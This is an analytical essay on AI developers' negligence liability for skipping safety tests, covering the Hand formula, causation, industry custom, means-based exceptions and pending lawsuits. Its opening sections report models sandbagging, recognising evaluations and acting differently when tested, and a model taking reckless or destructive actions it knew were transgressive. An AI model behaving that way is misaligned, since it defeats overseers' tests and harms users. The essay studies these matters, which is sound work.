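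All these faults were planted, but *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined odd behaviour that arose naturally. One model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 tries, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters, so the original names had evidently misled it. An AI agent can complete an investigation of this kind for $1 to $2. The researchers then tested three interpretability tools, and none helped another agent predict the effect of such edits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise reports that current tools such as activation oracles do not clearly help auditing agents.

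This is strong evidence against requiring an interpretability audit in place of behavioural tests, but weaker evidence about hidden faults, because Karvonen and colleagues began with behaviour that had already appeared. Behavioural tests also become less informative if a model acts differently when it detects a test. In an evaluation of destructive coding, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude recognised the test in 16% of cases, although its output never mentioned this. The figure for real conversations was below 1%. Nobody can verify these readings, but they generally fell or stayed the same when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. An interpretability audit may therefore help check whether behavioural tests are trustworthy.

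### What an audit costs

There appears to be no published price for a complete interpretability audit of a frontier model. The available figures cover parts of the work:

| Part of the work | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Human labour in the sandbagging game | 240 person-hours for five models, not counting preparation |
| Human labour in the sabotage audit | Up to 2 hours for five models, after automated testing |
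| Building a tool that describes activations | Reinforcement learning on two copies of the model; no price |
| Using that tool | Hundreds of tokens for each activation; no price |

At an assumed $200 an hour, the labour in the sandbagging game would cost $48,000, or $9,600 per model. Even the startup could pay that. The larger expense is probably building the tools and employing people who can use them, and Anthropic calls its own tool expensive. A company that trains frontier models is well placed to pay for this. A university lab that adapts a popular open model may avoid much of the expense, because researchers have released ready-made tools for several such models.

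A startup that uses another company's model over the internet usually has no access to the model's activations, so its claim is that it can't run an interpretability audit, whatever its budget. It could still ask the developer for audit results, or choose a model that comes with them.

### Testing the claim that audits are too immature

An unreliable audit can still be worth paying for. In the invented case, the expected harm is $10 million. An audit with a 13% chance of finding the fault would prevent $1.3 million of that harm, so it would seem well worth $100,000. The $2 million testing campaign halves the expected harm. An audit after the campaign would still prevent $650,000, or less if it tended to find the same faults. However, the 13% comes from one planted objective, and nobody knows whether it would hold for a different fault.

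False alarms are a more serious objection. A developer that acted on the first verdicts in the sandbagging game would have held back all three models that were not sandbagging and released one that was. Such an audit is not worth buying even at a low price, because its alarms do not distinguish faulty models from sound ones. Five models are too few to establish an error rate, and a developer could fairly argue that a regulator should have a reliable estimate of it before requiring such audits.

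The argument that interpretability methods are immature is therefore fairly strong for a developer that ran good behavioural tests but left out the interpretability audit. It does not excuse a developer that ran neither, since the weaknesses of probes and autoencoders do not justify skipping a two-hour review of test conversations. It is also weaker when the developer had a specific warning, such as signs that its model recognised tests, and had tools it could have used to investigate further.

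### From experimental method to expected precaution

Before careful developers could be expected to run interpretability audits, researchers would need to measure the audits' errors on many models, including sound ones. By the rule of three, auditors would have to clear about 30 sound models without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that an audit wrongly flags fewer than 10% of them, and the sandbagging and sabotage games included five sound models between them.

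The audit would also have to find faults that cheaper tests miss, and do so in models that acquired their faults in different ways. On the hardest AuditBench models, no tool of any kind improved on plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that success on models made by a single training method can create false confidence. Other auditors would need to get similar results when they repeated the procedure, and developers would need to know in advance which findings should delay a release.

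Large developers have started using these methods before that evidence exists. Anthropic used its description tool in the pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour window for alignment testing before the model became available in the company's agentic tools. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's safety tests, that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

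This makes it hard for a comparable company to argue that such audits are impossible. It could also help establish an industry custom, which a court may consider, or what a safety regulator calls relevant good practice. But one company's use is not yet a custom, and Anthropic tries to confirm the tool's findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. The practice has more bearing on Anthropic's own position, because a company that has built the tools and used them to find real problems in earlier models will struggle to argue that they were too experimental to use on the next one.

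## Negligence: weighing the cost of a test against the harm it would prevent

Leaving out a test was a breach if reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible person would take in the same circumstances, required running it. In American courts, a jury usually decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. The claimant normally points to a precaution the defendant left out. If that precaution is a safety test, the two sides have to argue about whether it was worth running. The best-known method for deciding this comes from a case about a barge.

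### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. The man who was supposed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. A federal appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner would be liable if

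B < P × L

The court concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

Under the *Hand formula*, omitting a precaution is negligent if its cost is less than the expected harm it would prevent. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the comparison depends on how much they reduce it. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025) gives the example of a railroad whose trains have a 50% chance each year of starting a fire that destroys $200,000 of crops. Electrifying the tracks would prevent every fire, but it would cost $200,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $100,000, so the railroad need not do it. Spark arresters would cost $35,000 and cut the chance of a fire to 30%. This would reduce the expected loss by $40,000 a year, so a railroad without them is negligent.

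For the testing campaign in the invented case, the expected harm prevented is

0.01 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $5 million

Skipping the campaign is therefore a breach if the campaign costs $2 million but not if it costs $8 million. The result is the same for the $10 billion company, the startup and the university lab, because the formula has no term for the defendant's wealth. Whether the law should adjust the standard to a developer's means is a separate debate. The actual harm of $1 billion doesn't affect breach either, because the formula uses the expected harm at the time of the decision.

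The formula can also help determine how much testing is enough. Pandya suggests comparing the cost of each further unit of a precaution with its added benefit. Since each further $2 million campaign prevents half as much harm as the one before, the developer would have to run two campaigns to avoid being in breach, but not a third.

Judges do not usually give juries the formula, and it does not apply to every defendant. Common carriers, such as bus companies, owe a higher standard of care, and courts may require them to take precautions that cost more than the harm they would prevent. If a court held AI developers to a similar standard, it might require even the $8 million campaign.

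### Estimating the chance of an undiscovered fault

The 1% chance of a fault is the most doubtful number in the calculation. The $2 million campaign is worth its price if the chance is above 0.4%, and the $8 million campaign if it is above 1.6%. For a new kind of model, an honest estimate might be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, which would put the expected harm prevented between $500,000 and $50 million and could justify either campaign or neither. Testing the model is the obvious way to narrow that range, but the developer did not test it.

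Pandya notes that Judge Hand himself warned that these quantities are hard to estimate, and that other scholars think insurers are best placed to estimate them. But they may be little help with the worst AI risks. According to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofits filed against five AI developers in November 2026, Anthropic has told prospective investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

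Uncertainty about the risk can be a reason to run a smaller test first. Suppose the developer of the invented model thinks there is a 90% chance that it is a fairly safe type, with a 0.1% chance of the fault, and a 10% chance that it is a risky type, with a 9.1% chance of the fault. The average is still 1%, so the $8 million campaign looks like poor value. But if the model is the risky type, the campaign would prevent $45.5 million of expected harm, a net gain of $37.5 million. Since there is a 10% chance of that, a pilot study that reliably identified the type would be worth up to a tenth of that gain, or $3.75 million. A developer who reasonably skips the full campaign could therefore still be negligent for not running a $200,000 pilot.

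There is a limit to how much a developer can gain from not knowing how likely harm is. Courts consider what risk a reasonable developer would have recognised, and a reasonable developer sometimes pays to investigate the risk.

### Acting on the result

A test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result, and the $5 million figure assumes that it always would. If the company would have fixed the fault or held the model back only 40% of the time, perhaps because it had already announced the release date, the campaign would prevent just $2 million of expected harm and would barely be worth its price. But a company should not be able to argue that testing was pointless because it would have ignored the findings, so the calculation should assume a developer that tests and then responds reasonably.

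A claimant can also argue that the developer should have taken several precautions together. In another of Pandya's examples, spark arresters cost $50,000 and save $40,000, while a water tank for putting out fires costs $15,000 and saves $12,500. Neither is worth buying alone. Together they cost $65,000 and save $89,500 because each makes the other more effective. Testing and repair can complement each other in the same way, since a red team is of little use without engineers who have time to fix the faults it finds, and those engineers need someone to find the faults.

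In the invented case the fix is free, but a costly fix would change little. A $100 million fix would add only $500,000 to the campaign's expected cost, because the developer would have a 0.5% chance of needing it. False alarms could matter more. If the campaign wrongly flagged 20% of sound models, and each false alarm cost $20 million in delay and needless repairs, the expected cost would rise from $2 million to about $6 million, and the campaign would no longer be worth running.

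### Counting delay and lost benefits

Pandya includes lost profit in the cost of a precaution. In his example, electrifying the railroad costs $35,000 a year but also reduces profit by $210,000, because it drives away enthusiasts who pay to ride coal-powered trains. The full cost is $245,000, so the railroad does not have to electrify.

Counting lost profit as a cost of testing would have an odd result: the developer with the most to gain from a quick release would have the weakest duty to test. If the $2 million campaign delayed a release by a month and the $10 billion company lost $4 million in profit, the total cost would be $6 million, and skipping the test would not be a breach. The university lab earns nothing from its model, so its cost would stay at $2 million, and skipping the test would be a breach.

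It makes more sense to count what society loses from a delay, leaving out profit that only moves to a rival. The public's lost benefits are a better argument for releasing early. If a month's delay deprived users of $150,000 of benefit a day, they would lose $4.5 million, more than the remaining $3 million of net benefit from the test. But only the improvement over models people can already use counts as a lost benefit, and a developer can often shorten the delay by testing earlier or by first releasing the model to a small group.

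### When nobody else tests either

A developer might point out that its competitors did not run the test either. Judge Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio that could receive weather forecasts, while other tugs that had heard the forecasts took shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, although a suitable set was cheap. The court held the tugs' owner liable. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

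The same reasoning applies to an AI industry that tests too little. If the $2 million campaign was worth running, the developer is not excused because five rivals also skipped it. Their omission is at most some evidence that the test's value was not obvious. Evidence that comparable developers routinely run a test is more useful to a claimant, because it makes it hard to argue that the test was impracticable or not worth the money.

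Custom may matter even more to jurors than it does in legal doctrine. Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), describes his earlier study in which 210 people judged negligence cases. He told them what share of people would have taken the precaution and whether it was worth its cost. Only the share affected their judgments. A developer that followed industry custom may therefore do better with a jury than *The T.J. Hooper* suggests.

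### Proving that the test would have made a difference

After proving breach, the claimant must also prove causation. She must show that the missing test would probably have found the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it or changed the release. These probabilities multiply. If the test had an 80% chance of finding the fault and the developer had a 60% chance of acting on it, the chance of preventing the injury was 48%, which is less than even, so her claim fails.

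The 1% chance of a fault matters for breach but not for causation, because by the time of the trial everyone knows that the fault was there. Causation depends on the campaign's chance of finding it, which was 50%, and the standard requires more than 50%. The claimant can meet that standard by arguing that the developer should have run two campaigns, since each was worth its $2 million and together they would have had a 75% chance of finding the fault.

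This does not always work. Suppose each campaign would have found the fault only 25% of the time. The first would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm and the second about $1.9 million, so the developer would have to run only one. Skipping it would be a breach, but no victim could show that it would probably have prevented the harm. Developers could repeatedly skip such tests without paying for the harm.

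Rare faults make causation harder to prove. To have an even chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability *p* on each run, a tester needs about 0.69/*p* independent runs. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, that means about 6,900 runs, which would cost about $13,000 at the $1.84 average for the agent benchmarks described earlier, or $3.2 million at *PaperBench* prices. A claimant has to describe a test large enough that it would probably have found the fault but cheap enough to be worth running.

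Causation may therefore protect a developer more than arguing that it could not afford the test. Only a poor developer can make that argument, and a court may well reject it. If causation cannot be proved, the $10 billion company benefits as much as the startup, even when the breach is plain. The claimant also has the burden of proof, so she has to show what a test that nobody ran would have found.

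Besides arguing that the release itself was careless, the plaintiff might ask the court to shift the burden of proof on causation to the developer. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one. There were no witnesses, partly because there was no lifeguard, so the California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. A developer that skips a test is likewise responsible for a gap in the evidence. However, *Haft* involved a breach of a specific safety statute, and a court might not extend it to a test that no statute required.

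Under English law, a developer that claims it would have released the model whatever the test showed would also have to show that the release would have been reasonable. In *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to attend a child and said that she would not have given the life-saving treatment even if she had come. The House of Lords held that this would defeat the claim only if withholding the treatment would have been acceptable. The doctor won on that point because respectable medical opinion supported her approach. A developer would find it much harder to justify releasing a model with a known $1 billion fault.

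Courts could also award damages for a lost chance. A victim whose injury had a 25% chance of being avoided would recover 25% of her loss. Some American states allow this, but mostly in medical cases.

### Pending lawsuits over testing

Several suits accuse OpenAI of rushing its safety testing. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents allege that the company cut safety testing of GPT-4o from several months to one week, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overrode staff who objected, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*. OpenAI had not directly addressed those allegations when the report appeared. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that testing was cut to one week, and quotes an employee as saying that the company planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

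If this is true, OpenAI mainly saved time. Its lawyers could argue that several more months of testing would have been costly, but much of that cost would have been business lost to Google. Causation looks like the harder issue for the plaintiffs. They would need evidence that longer testing would have revealed how the model behaved in the conversations that harmed them, and that OpenAI would then have changed the model. The remark about the party is awkward for both sides because it suggests that OpenAI was careless, but also that a bad test result might not have stopped the launch.

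The Raines also make an argument that doesn't depend on guessing what a longer test would have found. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that OpenAI already had technology to stop dangerous conversations and used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but not conversations about self-harm. If so, extending that safeguard would probably have been much cheaper than developing a new one.

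In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, all including negligence claims. One concerns the suicide of Mathias Habib, aged 15, and the others concern Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis. The group expects the suits to join the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. Bernard and Hendrix list a fourth private suit, by James Gates, filed there the same week.

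The eight state attorneys general who sued that week are mainly challenging OpenAI's safety claims, and a court could decide without using the Hand formula whether those claims were misleading. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

On 12 November 2026, the four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law, rather than claiming damages for negligence. They want to block the development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they also argue the companies are creating a public nuisance. The nonprofits allege that no reliable method exists for controlling these systems, and they use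 this as a reason to stop development. A developer might say much the same to explain why it missed a fault.

All these claims are allegations. Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the November suit as of the day after filing, and there appears to be no court finding yet that any of these companies tested too little. (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an earlier suit over a teenager's death, is more important for product liability.)

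Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The reported defence does not include a lack of money. If OpenAI's arguments about foreseeability and duty succeed, the court will not need to consider what more testing would have cost.

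### How lay people weigh the cost

If one of these negligence claims reaches a jury, the jurors may not follow the Hand formula. Jaeger ran five experiments with 1,046 American adults recruited online. Each participant read one short case and rated the defendant's negligence from 1 to 8. The case stated the cost of the missing precaution, the probability of harm without it and the size of the harm. Jaeger varied these so that the low cost was always less than the expected harm and the high cost was always more.

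In the first case, a farmer chose a cheap method that risked a landslide onto a neighbour's barn. In the second, the owner of a cricket field did not put up a safety net, and a ball hit someone in the park next door. The third experiment repeated the cricket case with a company as the defendant. The fourth repeated the farmer case with new numbers, and the fifth also told participants what a cost-benefit analysis recommended.

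| Case and defendant | Participants | Low and high cost of precaution | Average rating at low and high cost | Average rating at low and high probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landslide, individual | 214 | $6 and $100,000 | 5.9 and 4.3 | 4.7 and 5.6 |
| Cricket, individual | 199 | $4 and $14,400 | 7.0 and 6.2 | 6.3 and 6.8 |
| Cricket, company | 209 | $4 and $14,400 | No significant difference | 6.5 and 7.2 |
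| Landslide, new numbers | 215 | $90 and $9,000 | 5.5 and 4.7 | 4.4 and 5.8 |
| Landslide, with cost-benefit advice | 209 | $90 and $9,000 | 6.3 and 5.0 | 5.1 and 6.1 |

Participants were more lenient towards an individual who had skipped an expensive precaution, as the formula predicts. But a higher probability of harm made them harsher in every experiment, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. In the first experiment, 44% of those asked thought the farmer negligent for not spending $100,000 to avoid a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn, an expected loss of $800.

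The result for the company is the most relevant to AI developers. The experiment did not detect that a net costing $14,400 gave the cricket company a better excuse than one costing $4. Jaeger cautions that this may be chance, since only one experiment had a company as the defendant. The result fits earlier research in which people held companies to a higher standard, and the legal scholar Francis Bohlen's remark in 1924 that people always assume a corporation has unlimited resources. But the experiments varied what the precaution cost, not what the defendant could afford, so they do not show how a jury would treat a startup with $1.5 million left.

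The size of the possible harm had a separate effect in only one of the five experiments. That could help a developer whose model has a small chance of causing a disaster. A 1% chance of $1 billion of harm and a 50% chance of $20 million have the same expected harm, but jurors who respond mainly to probability would likely judge the second more harshly. However, jurors in a real trial would know that the disaster happened, and Jaeger cites research showing that the outcome affects lay judgments of reasonableness even though in theory it should not.

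These were written cases with exact figures, which real trials almost never have, and the cost, probability and size of the harm together never explained more than 21% of the variation in ratings. Still, the results suggest that a jury might find the company that skips the $8 million campaign negligent, even though its decision is correct under the Hand formula.

### The objection to adding everything up

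Jurors who depart from the formula are not necessarily wrong. Critics object that the formula adds up costs and risks that fall on different people, so small savings for many can outweigh a grave danger to a few.

Suppose the $1 billion of harm is the deaths of 100 particular people, valued at $10 million each. Skipping the $8 million testing campaign adds half a percentage point to each person's chance of dying. If the developer has 100 million users and would have passed the cost on to them, each user saves 8 cents. Under the formula, skipping the test is justified because its $8 million cost exceeds the $5 million of expected harm it would prevent. But it is hard to see how a user could justify to one of the 100 people an added 1-in-200 chance of death to save 8 cents. Jaeger points to an alternative, the legal scholar Emad Atiq's "disaggregated" Hand formula, which does not sum costs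 and harms across people.

The objection is much weaker if the people who save money are the same people who bear the risk. Suppose the 100 victims could be any of the 100 million users. Each user's added chance of death is then 1 in 200 million. At $10 million a life, removing that risk is worth 5 cents to each user, but the test would cost each of them 8 cents. Many would reasonably prefer to keep the money. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether a model endangers its own users or outsiders who gain nothing from it, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

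Kantian theories of negligence are based on the idea that people are free and equal and that nobody may treat others merely as a means. Under the strongest versions, it is wrong to impose a significant risk on people without their consent, whatever it would cost to avoid. Jaeger finds this view in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a ball from a cricket ground. Lord Reid, one of the judges, thought the court should consider the likelihood and seriousness of an injury but not "the difficulty of remedial measures".

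This approach would not always be stricter with developers. The woman lost because the judges thought the chance of an injury was too small, and no Kantian theorist has yet given a figure for when a risk becomes significant. A court that thought a 1% chance of a fault was insignificant might excuse even the developer that skipped the $2 million campaign. Lord Reid later accepted that people should eliminate small but real risks when they can do so easily, which makes cost relevant again in such cases.

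In his view, though, lack of resources is no defence when the risk is significant. He thought that if the club could not play cricket without endangering its neighbours, it should not play there at all. By the same reasoning, a startup that could not make its model safe enough for $1.5 million should not have released it.

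## Whether a developer's own means should count

Under the Hand formula, it makes no difference that the startup has only $1.5 million left. Its lawyers could still argue that reasonable care means the care a developer in its position could afford. Courts usually reject this argument, but they consider what a defendant can afford in a few kinds of case. The startup would have to show that it resembles the defendants in one of them.

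### The objective standard

Negligence law applies an *objective standard*, which compares a defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, even if the defendant could not have done as well. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man kept a stack of hay near his neighbour's cottages despite warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned down. He argued that he had honestly used his best judgment. The court rejected this argument because a standard based on each person's own judgment would be as variable as "the length of the foot of each individual".

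Courts treat a lack of money much like a lack of judgment, in that neither generally excuses carelessness. A driver who cannot afford new brakes is negligent if he drives with worn ones, and American courts usually keep evidence of a defendant's wealth from jurors deciding whether there was a breach. One reason is that other people cannot protect themselves against a shortage they don't know about. A pedestrian can't tell which drivers are too poor to repair their brakes, just as someone using a chatbot can't tell how much money its developer had left for testing.

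The law makes allowances for some personal limits. A blind person has to take only the care that a reasonable blind person would take, and courts compare children with other children of the same age. But a child who drives a car usually has to meet the adult standard, because driving is dangerous and the child did not have to do it. Releasing a model that might cause $1 billion of harm is closer to the driving case, because it is also dangerous and the developer does not have to do it.

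### Landowners who did not create the hazard

The best-known exception for people of limited means comes from the Privy Council's *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), an appeal from Australia. Lightning set fire to a 100-foot gum tree on Allan Goldman's land. He had the tree cut down the next day and could then have put the fire out with water, but he left it to burn itself out. Three days later a strong wind revived the fire, which spread to his neighbours' properties.

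Goldman lost, since the water would have cost him almost nothing. But Lord Wilberforce, who gave the court's opinion, considered owners who face hazards that are more expensive to deal with. He reasoned that such an owner has had the danger "thrust upon him through no seeking or fault of his own", so he should have to do only what is reasonable in his individual circumstances. A small owner who does what he can and promptly asks his neighbour for help may have done enough.

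English courts adopted this approach in *Leakey v National Trust* (1979). As Fea recounts in *Means Test Liability* (1983), the National Trust, a conservation charity, owned a large mound that cracked when a wet autumn followed a very dry summer. Earth fell on the neighbours' land, and the Trust invited them to deal with the problem themselves. The court held that the Trust had a duty to act. Lord Justice Megaw added that an owner's ability to find the money is relevant when the work is expensive, though he wanted only a broad assessment and did not expect courts to inspect bank accounts. If major works were the only remedy, an owner might meet this duty by letting the neighbours carry them out at their own expense or by offering to share the cost.

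Fea objected that this could treat a poor owner who had been extremely careless more leniently than a rich one who had been careful. She also worried that making the duty grow with an owner's wealth would discourage large organisations from keeping parks and reserves open to the public.

The exception doesn't fit a developer well, because the developer built the model and chose to release it. It would suit a volunteer-run website that hosts thousands of other people's models and learns that one of them is dangerous. The volunteers might do enough by taking the model down and warning its maker, without paying for any tests. The startup could follow Lord Wilberforce's advice and ask for help, perhaps from a government testing institute or a large customer. Unlike a landowner, who has to act before the fire spreads, the startup can keep its model unreleased until somebody agrees to help.

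The startup has more in common with the defendant in *Abbahall Ltd v Smee* (2002), a decision of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. Miss Smee had acquired the upper floors and roof of a London building by squatting, and the roof leaked into the business premises below. She lived on state benefits and would not pay for repairs. The trial judge ordered her to contribute only a quarter of the cost, partly because she had so little money.

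The appeal court raised Miss Smee's share to half because the roof protected both owners about equally. Mr Justice Munby thought it absurd that a neighbour's bill should depend on whether she was rich or poor, and asked whether her share would have to go up if she won the lottery. In his view, she was "choosing to live in a property she cannot afford". He accepted that a defendant's means would be relevant in many other cases, including ones like *Goldman*.

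A startup that releases a model it cannot afford to test has made a similar choice, and with less excuse, since Miss Smee would have had to leave her home. The trial judge also noted that her property was worth some £250,000, so she was short of income but not of assets. A startup with $1.5 million in the bank may likewise have shares worth $50 million, and could sell some of them to pay for a $2 million test. (The appeal court had no evidence on whether Miss Smee could have borrowed against the flat.)

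### Public authorities with fixed budgets

Some legislatures protect public bodies that lack money. Section 42 of New South Wales's *Civil Liability Act 2002* sets out four principles for deciding whether a public authority owed a duty of care or breached it. Courts must accept that the resources reasonably available to the authority limit its functions, and its general allocation of those resources is "not open to challenge". Courts must also consider the whole range of the authority's activities. The authority may use its compliance with general procedures and standards as evidence that it acted properly.

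This can defeat a claim entirely. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, a local council successfully relied on section 42 in *Kempsey Shire Council v Five Star Medical Centre* (2018). But the protection has limits. Mondaq's *Unallocated funds are now fair go for negligence claims against councils* describes a shift in how the section applies to money a council has not allocated. *Nuisance Liability Under the Civil Liability Act 2002 (NSW)* (Govic, 2025) reports a ruling that section 42 protects authorities from claims in negligence but not in nuisance, the law on interference with a neighbour's land.

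English judges can take a public body's other commitments into account without such a statute. Estates Gazette describes a case in which a highway authority's failure to deal with flooding damaged nearby property. The court accepted that an authority holds its money for public purposes and faces many competing demands for it. The authority still lost, partly because it needed to deal with the flooding anyway to keep the roads safe for motorists.

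These rules make sense for a council, which cannot stop maintaining roads because it is short of money. If a court ordered it to spend more on kerbs, it might have to spend less on bridges, and judges are poorly placed to make that decision for elected councillors. A developer has no comparable obligation to release models. Even if a state university counted as a public authority, section 42 concerns functions that the authority is required to exercise, and nobody requires a university lab to put a new model online.

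The rule against challenging budgets would also be far too generous to a private company. The $10 billion company that gave its safety team only $1 million would escape liability for skipping the $2 million campaign, because the court could not question the budget. A government institute that tests other people's models has a better claim to this kind of protection, because it has a fixed budget and must decide which models to test first. If it never tested a model that later caused harm, its lack of staff might be a good defence, but the model's developer could not rely on that defence.

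### Doctors without equipment

*Hall v. Hilbun*, decided by the Mississippi Supreme Court in 1985, concerned the death of Terry Hall after abdominal surgery. Her surgeon had no contact with her during her last 14 hours. An expert from Ohio would have testified that the surgeon should have checked on her, or told the nurses to call him if her pulse or temperature passed certain limits. The trial judge excluded most of this evidence because the expert did not know the standard of practice in the surgeon's town.

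The Mississippi Supreme Court replaced the local standard for doctors' knowledge, skill and judgment with a national one, but made an allowance for equipment, staff and other resources, which vary widely between cities and rural areas. A doctor in a poor rural county would not be at fault for failing to perform a CAT scan if no scanner was reasonably available. *The Medical Standard of Care in Mississippi*, a law review article on the ruling, describes the effect of local factors on the new standard as minimal.

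A doctor without a scanner must still know what her equipment cannot do and what larger hospitals nearby can offer. The court said that whether she should transfer a patient would depend on the urgency of the case, the risk of the journey, and whether the other hospital was sufficiently better to justify the trouble and expense. A lack of equipment would not excuse her for omitting a precaution that takes few resources, such as telling a nurse when to call.

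The allowance protects doctors who treat people who are already ill. If the law held a rural doctor to the standard of a well-equipped hospital, she might turn patients away, and some of them would be worse off. A startup seldom has this reason for going ahead with too few resources. Most people can wait another month for a new model, and the startup can send it to a better-equipped tester in the meantime. The startup would have a stronger argument in an emergency, for example if only its model could detect a cyberattack that was already under way. But that urgent need would be a reason for any developer to release such a model early, including the $10 billion company.

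### Feasibility for an industry

American workplace-safety law has a more developed approach to what firms can afford. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets limits on toxic substances that protect workers as far as is "feasible". OSHA considers whether the technology exists and whether the industry can bear the cost.

In *American Textile Manufacturers v. Donovan* (1981), cotton companies challenged an OSHA limit on dust that causes a disabling lung disease, arguing that the agency had to show that the benefits bore a reasonable relation to the costs. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because Congress had already decided to put workers' health first, limited only by feasibility. The Court accepted that the standard was economically feasible because OSHA estimated that it would cost $656.5 million, and an earlier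 study had found that the industry as a whole could survive a stricter limit costing $2.7 billion.

OSHA had acknowledged that "some marginal employers may shut down" because of the rule. This did not make the rule infeasible, because OSHA was considering the industry's long-term profitability and competitiveness. The Court quoted an earlier appeal ruling, *United Steelworkers v. Marshall*, which tested whether a standard threatened an industry's competitive stability. That ruling upheld most of a rule limiting lead in workplace air to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC v. Marshall* (1980). OSHA later revised its feasibility findings for certain industries, as it explained in *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1981).

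Congress let employers apply for extra time if they could not get the staff, materials or building work they needed, but ruled out economic hardship as a reason. It also made small businesses eligible for government loans to help them comply. Workers at a poor firm were therefore entitled to the same protection as workers at other firms.

To apply this to AI, a regulator would have to decide which developers belong to the same industry. Suppose 10 companies each have $10 billion in annual revenue and 90 startups each have $1.5 million in the bank. If every developer had to run a $2 million testing campaign, the total cost would be $200 million, or 0.2% of the large companies' combined annual revenue. The rule looks easily feasible for the industry as a whole, but not for the startups if the regulator treats them as a separate industry. And if 90 of the 100 firms had to close, the startups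 could argue that the rule threatened the industry's competitive stability, even though the remaining firms could easily pay.

An employer can also plead infeasibility when OSHA accuses it of breaking a standard. This defence does consider the individual employer's situation, but the employer must prove both that it could not comply and that it either protected its workers in some other way or had no feasible alternative.

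That second part would be a useful requirement for developers. A startup that could not pay for the $2 million campaign would have to show what it did instead. It might have released the model to a small group of users, blocked its riskiest uses or watched for early signs of trouble. If the expected harm is proportional to the number of users, releasing the model to only half of them prevents $5 million of it, as much as the campaign would have. A startup that did this would have a much better defence than one that skipped the test and released the model to everybody. The university lab may have fewer alternatives if it lets people download its model, because it cannot take back the copies.

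### The case for counting means

The strongest moral argument for considering wealth is that the same bill can be trivial for one person and disastrous for another. Keren-Paz (2003), in *Egalitarianism as Justification*, gives the example of two neighbours, George and Elaine. George earns $1,000 a month, supports a sick daughter and heats his house with cheap coal. Elaine earns $18,000 a month, and the smoke costs her $900 of it. Cleaner coal would cost George another $600 a month. He is negligent under the Hand formula, since $600 is less than $900, but he would have to give up 60% of his income to save Elaine 5% of hers.

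Keren-Paz then reverses the example. Elaine's cheap coal costs George $600 a month, and cleaner coal would cost her another $900, so the formula does not require her to switch. Keren-Paz still thinks that she is negligent and that George, in the first example, is not. On this view George doesn't need an excuse, because he acted reasonably. Keren-Paz defends this by appealing to both people's needs and equality, arguing that the law should compare how heavily a burden weighs on each person and not just its price in dollars.

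Economists often assume that a person's well-being rises with the logarithm of income. On that assumption, George's loss from buying the cleaner coal in the first example would be −ln(400/1,000), or about 0.92, and Elaine's loss from the smoke is −ln(17,100/18,000), or about 0.05. By this rough measure, George would lose about 18 times as much well-being as Elaine does.

Jennifer Arlen reached a related conclusion through economic analysis in *Should Defendants' Wealth Matter?* (1992). Standard models of negligence treat a dollar as equally important to everyone. Arlen instead assumed that people are risk-averse, as they are when each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. She argued that the efficient level of care then rises with the injurer's wealth.

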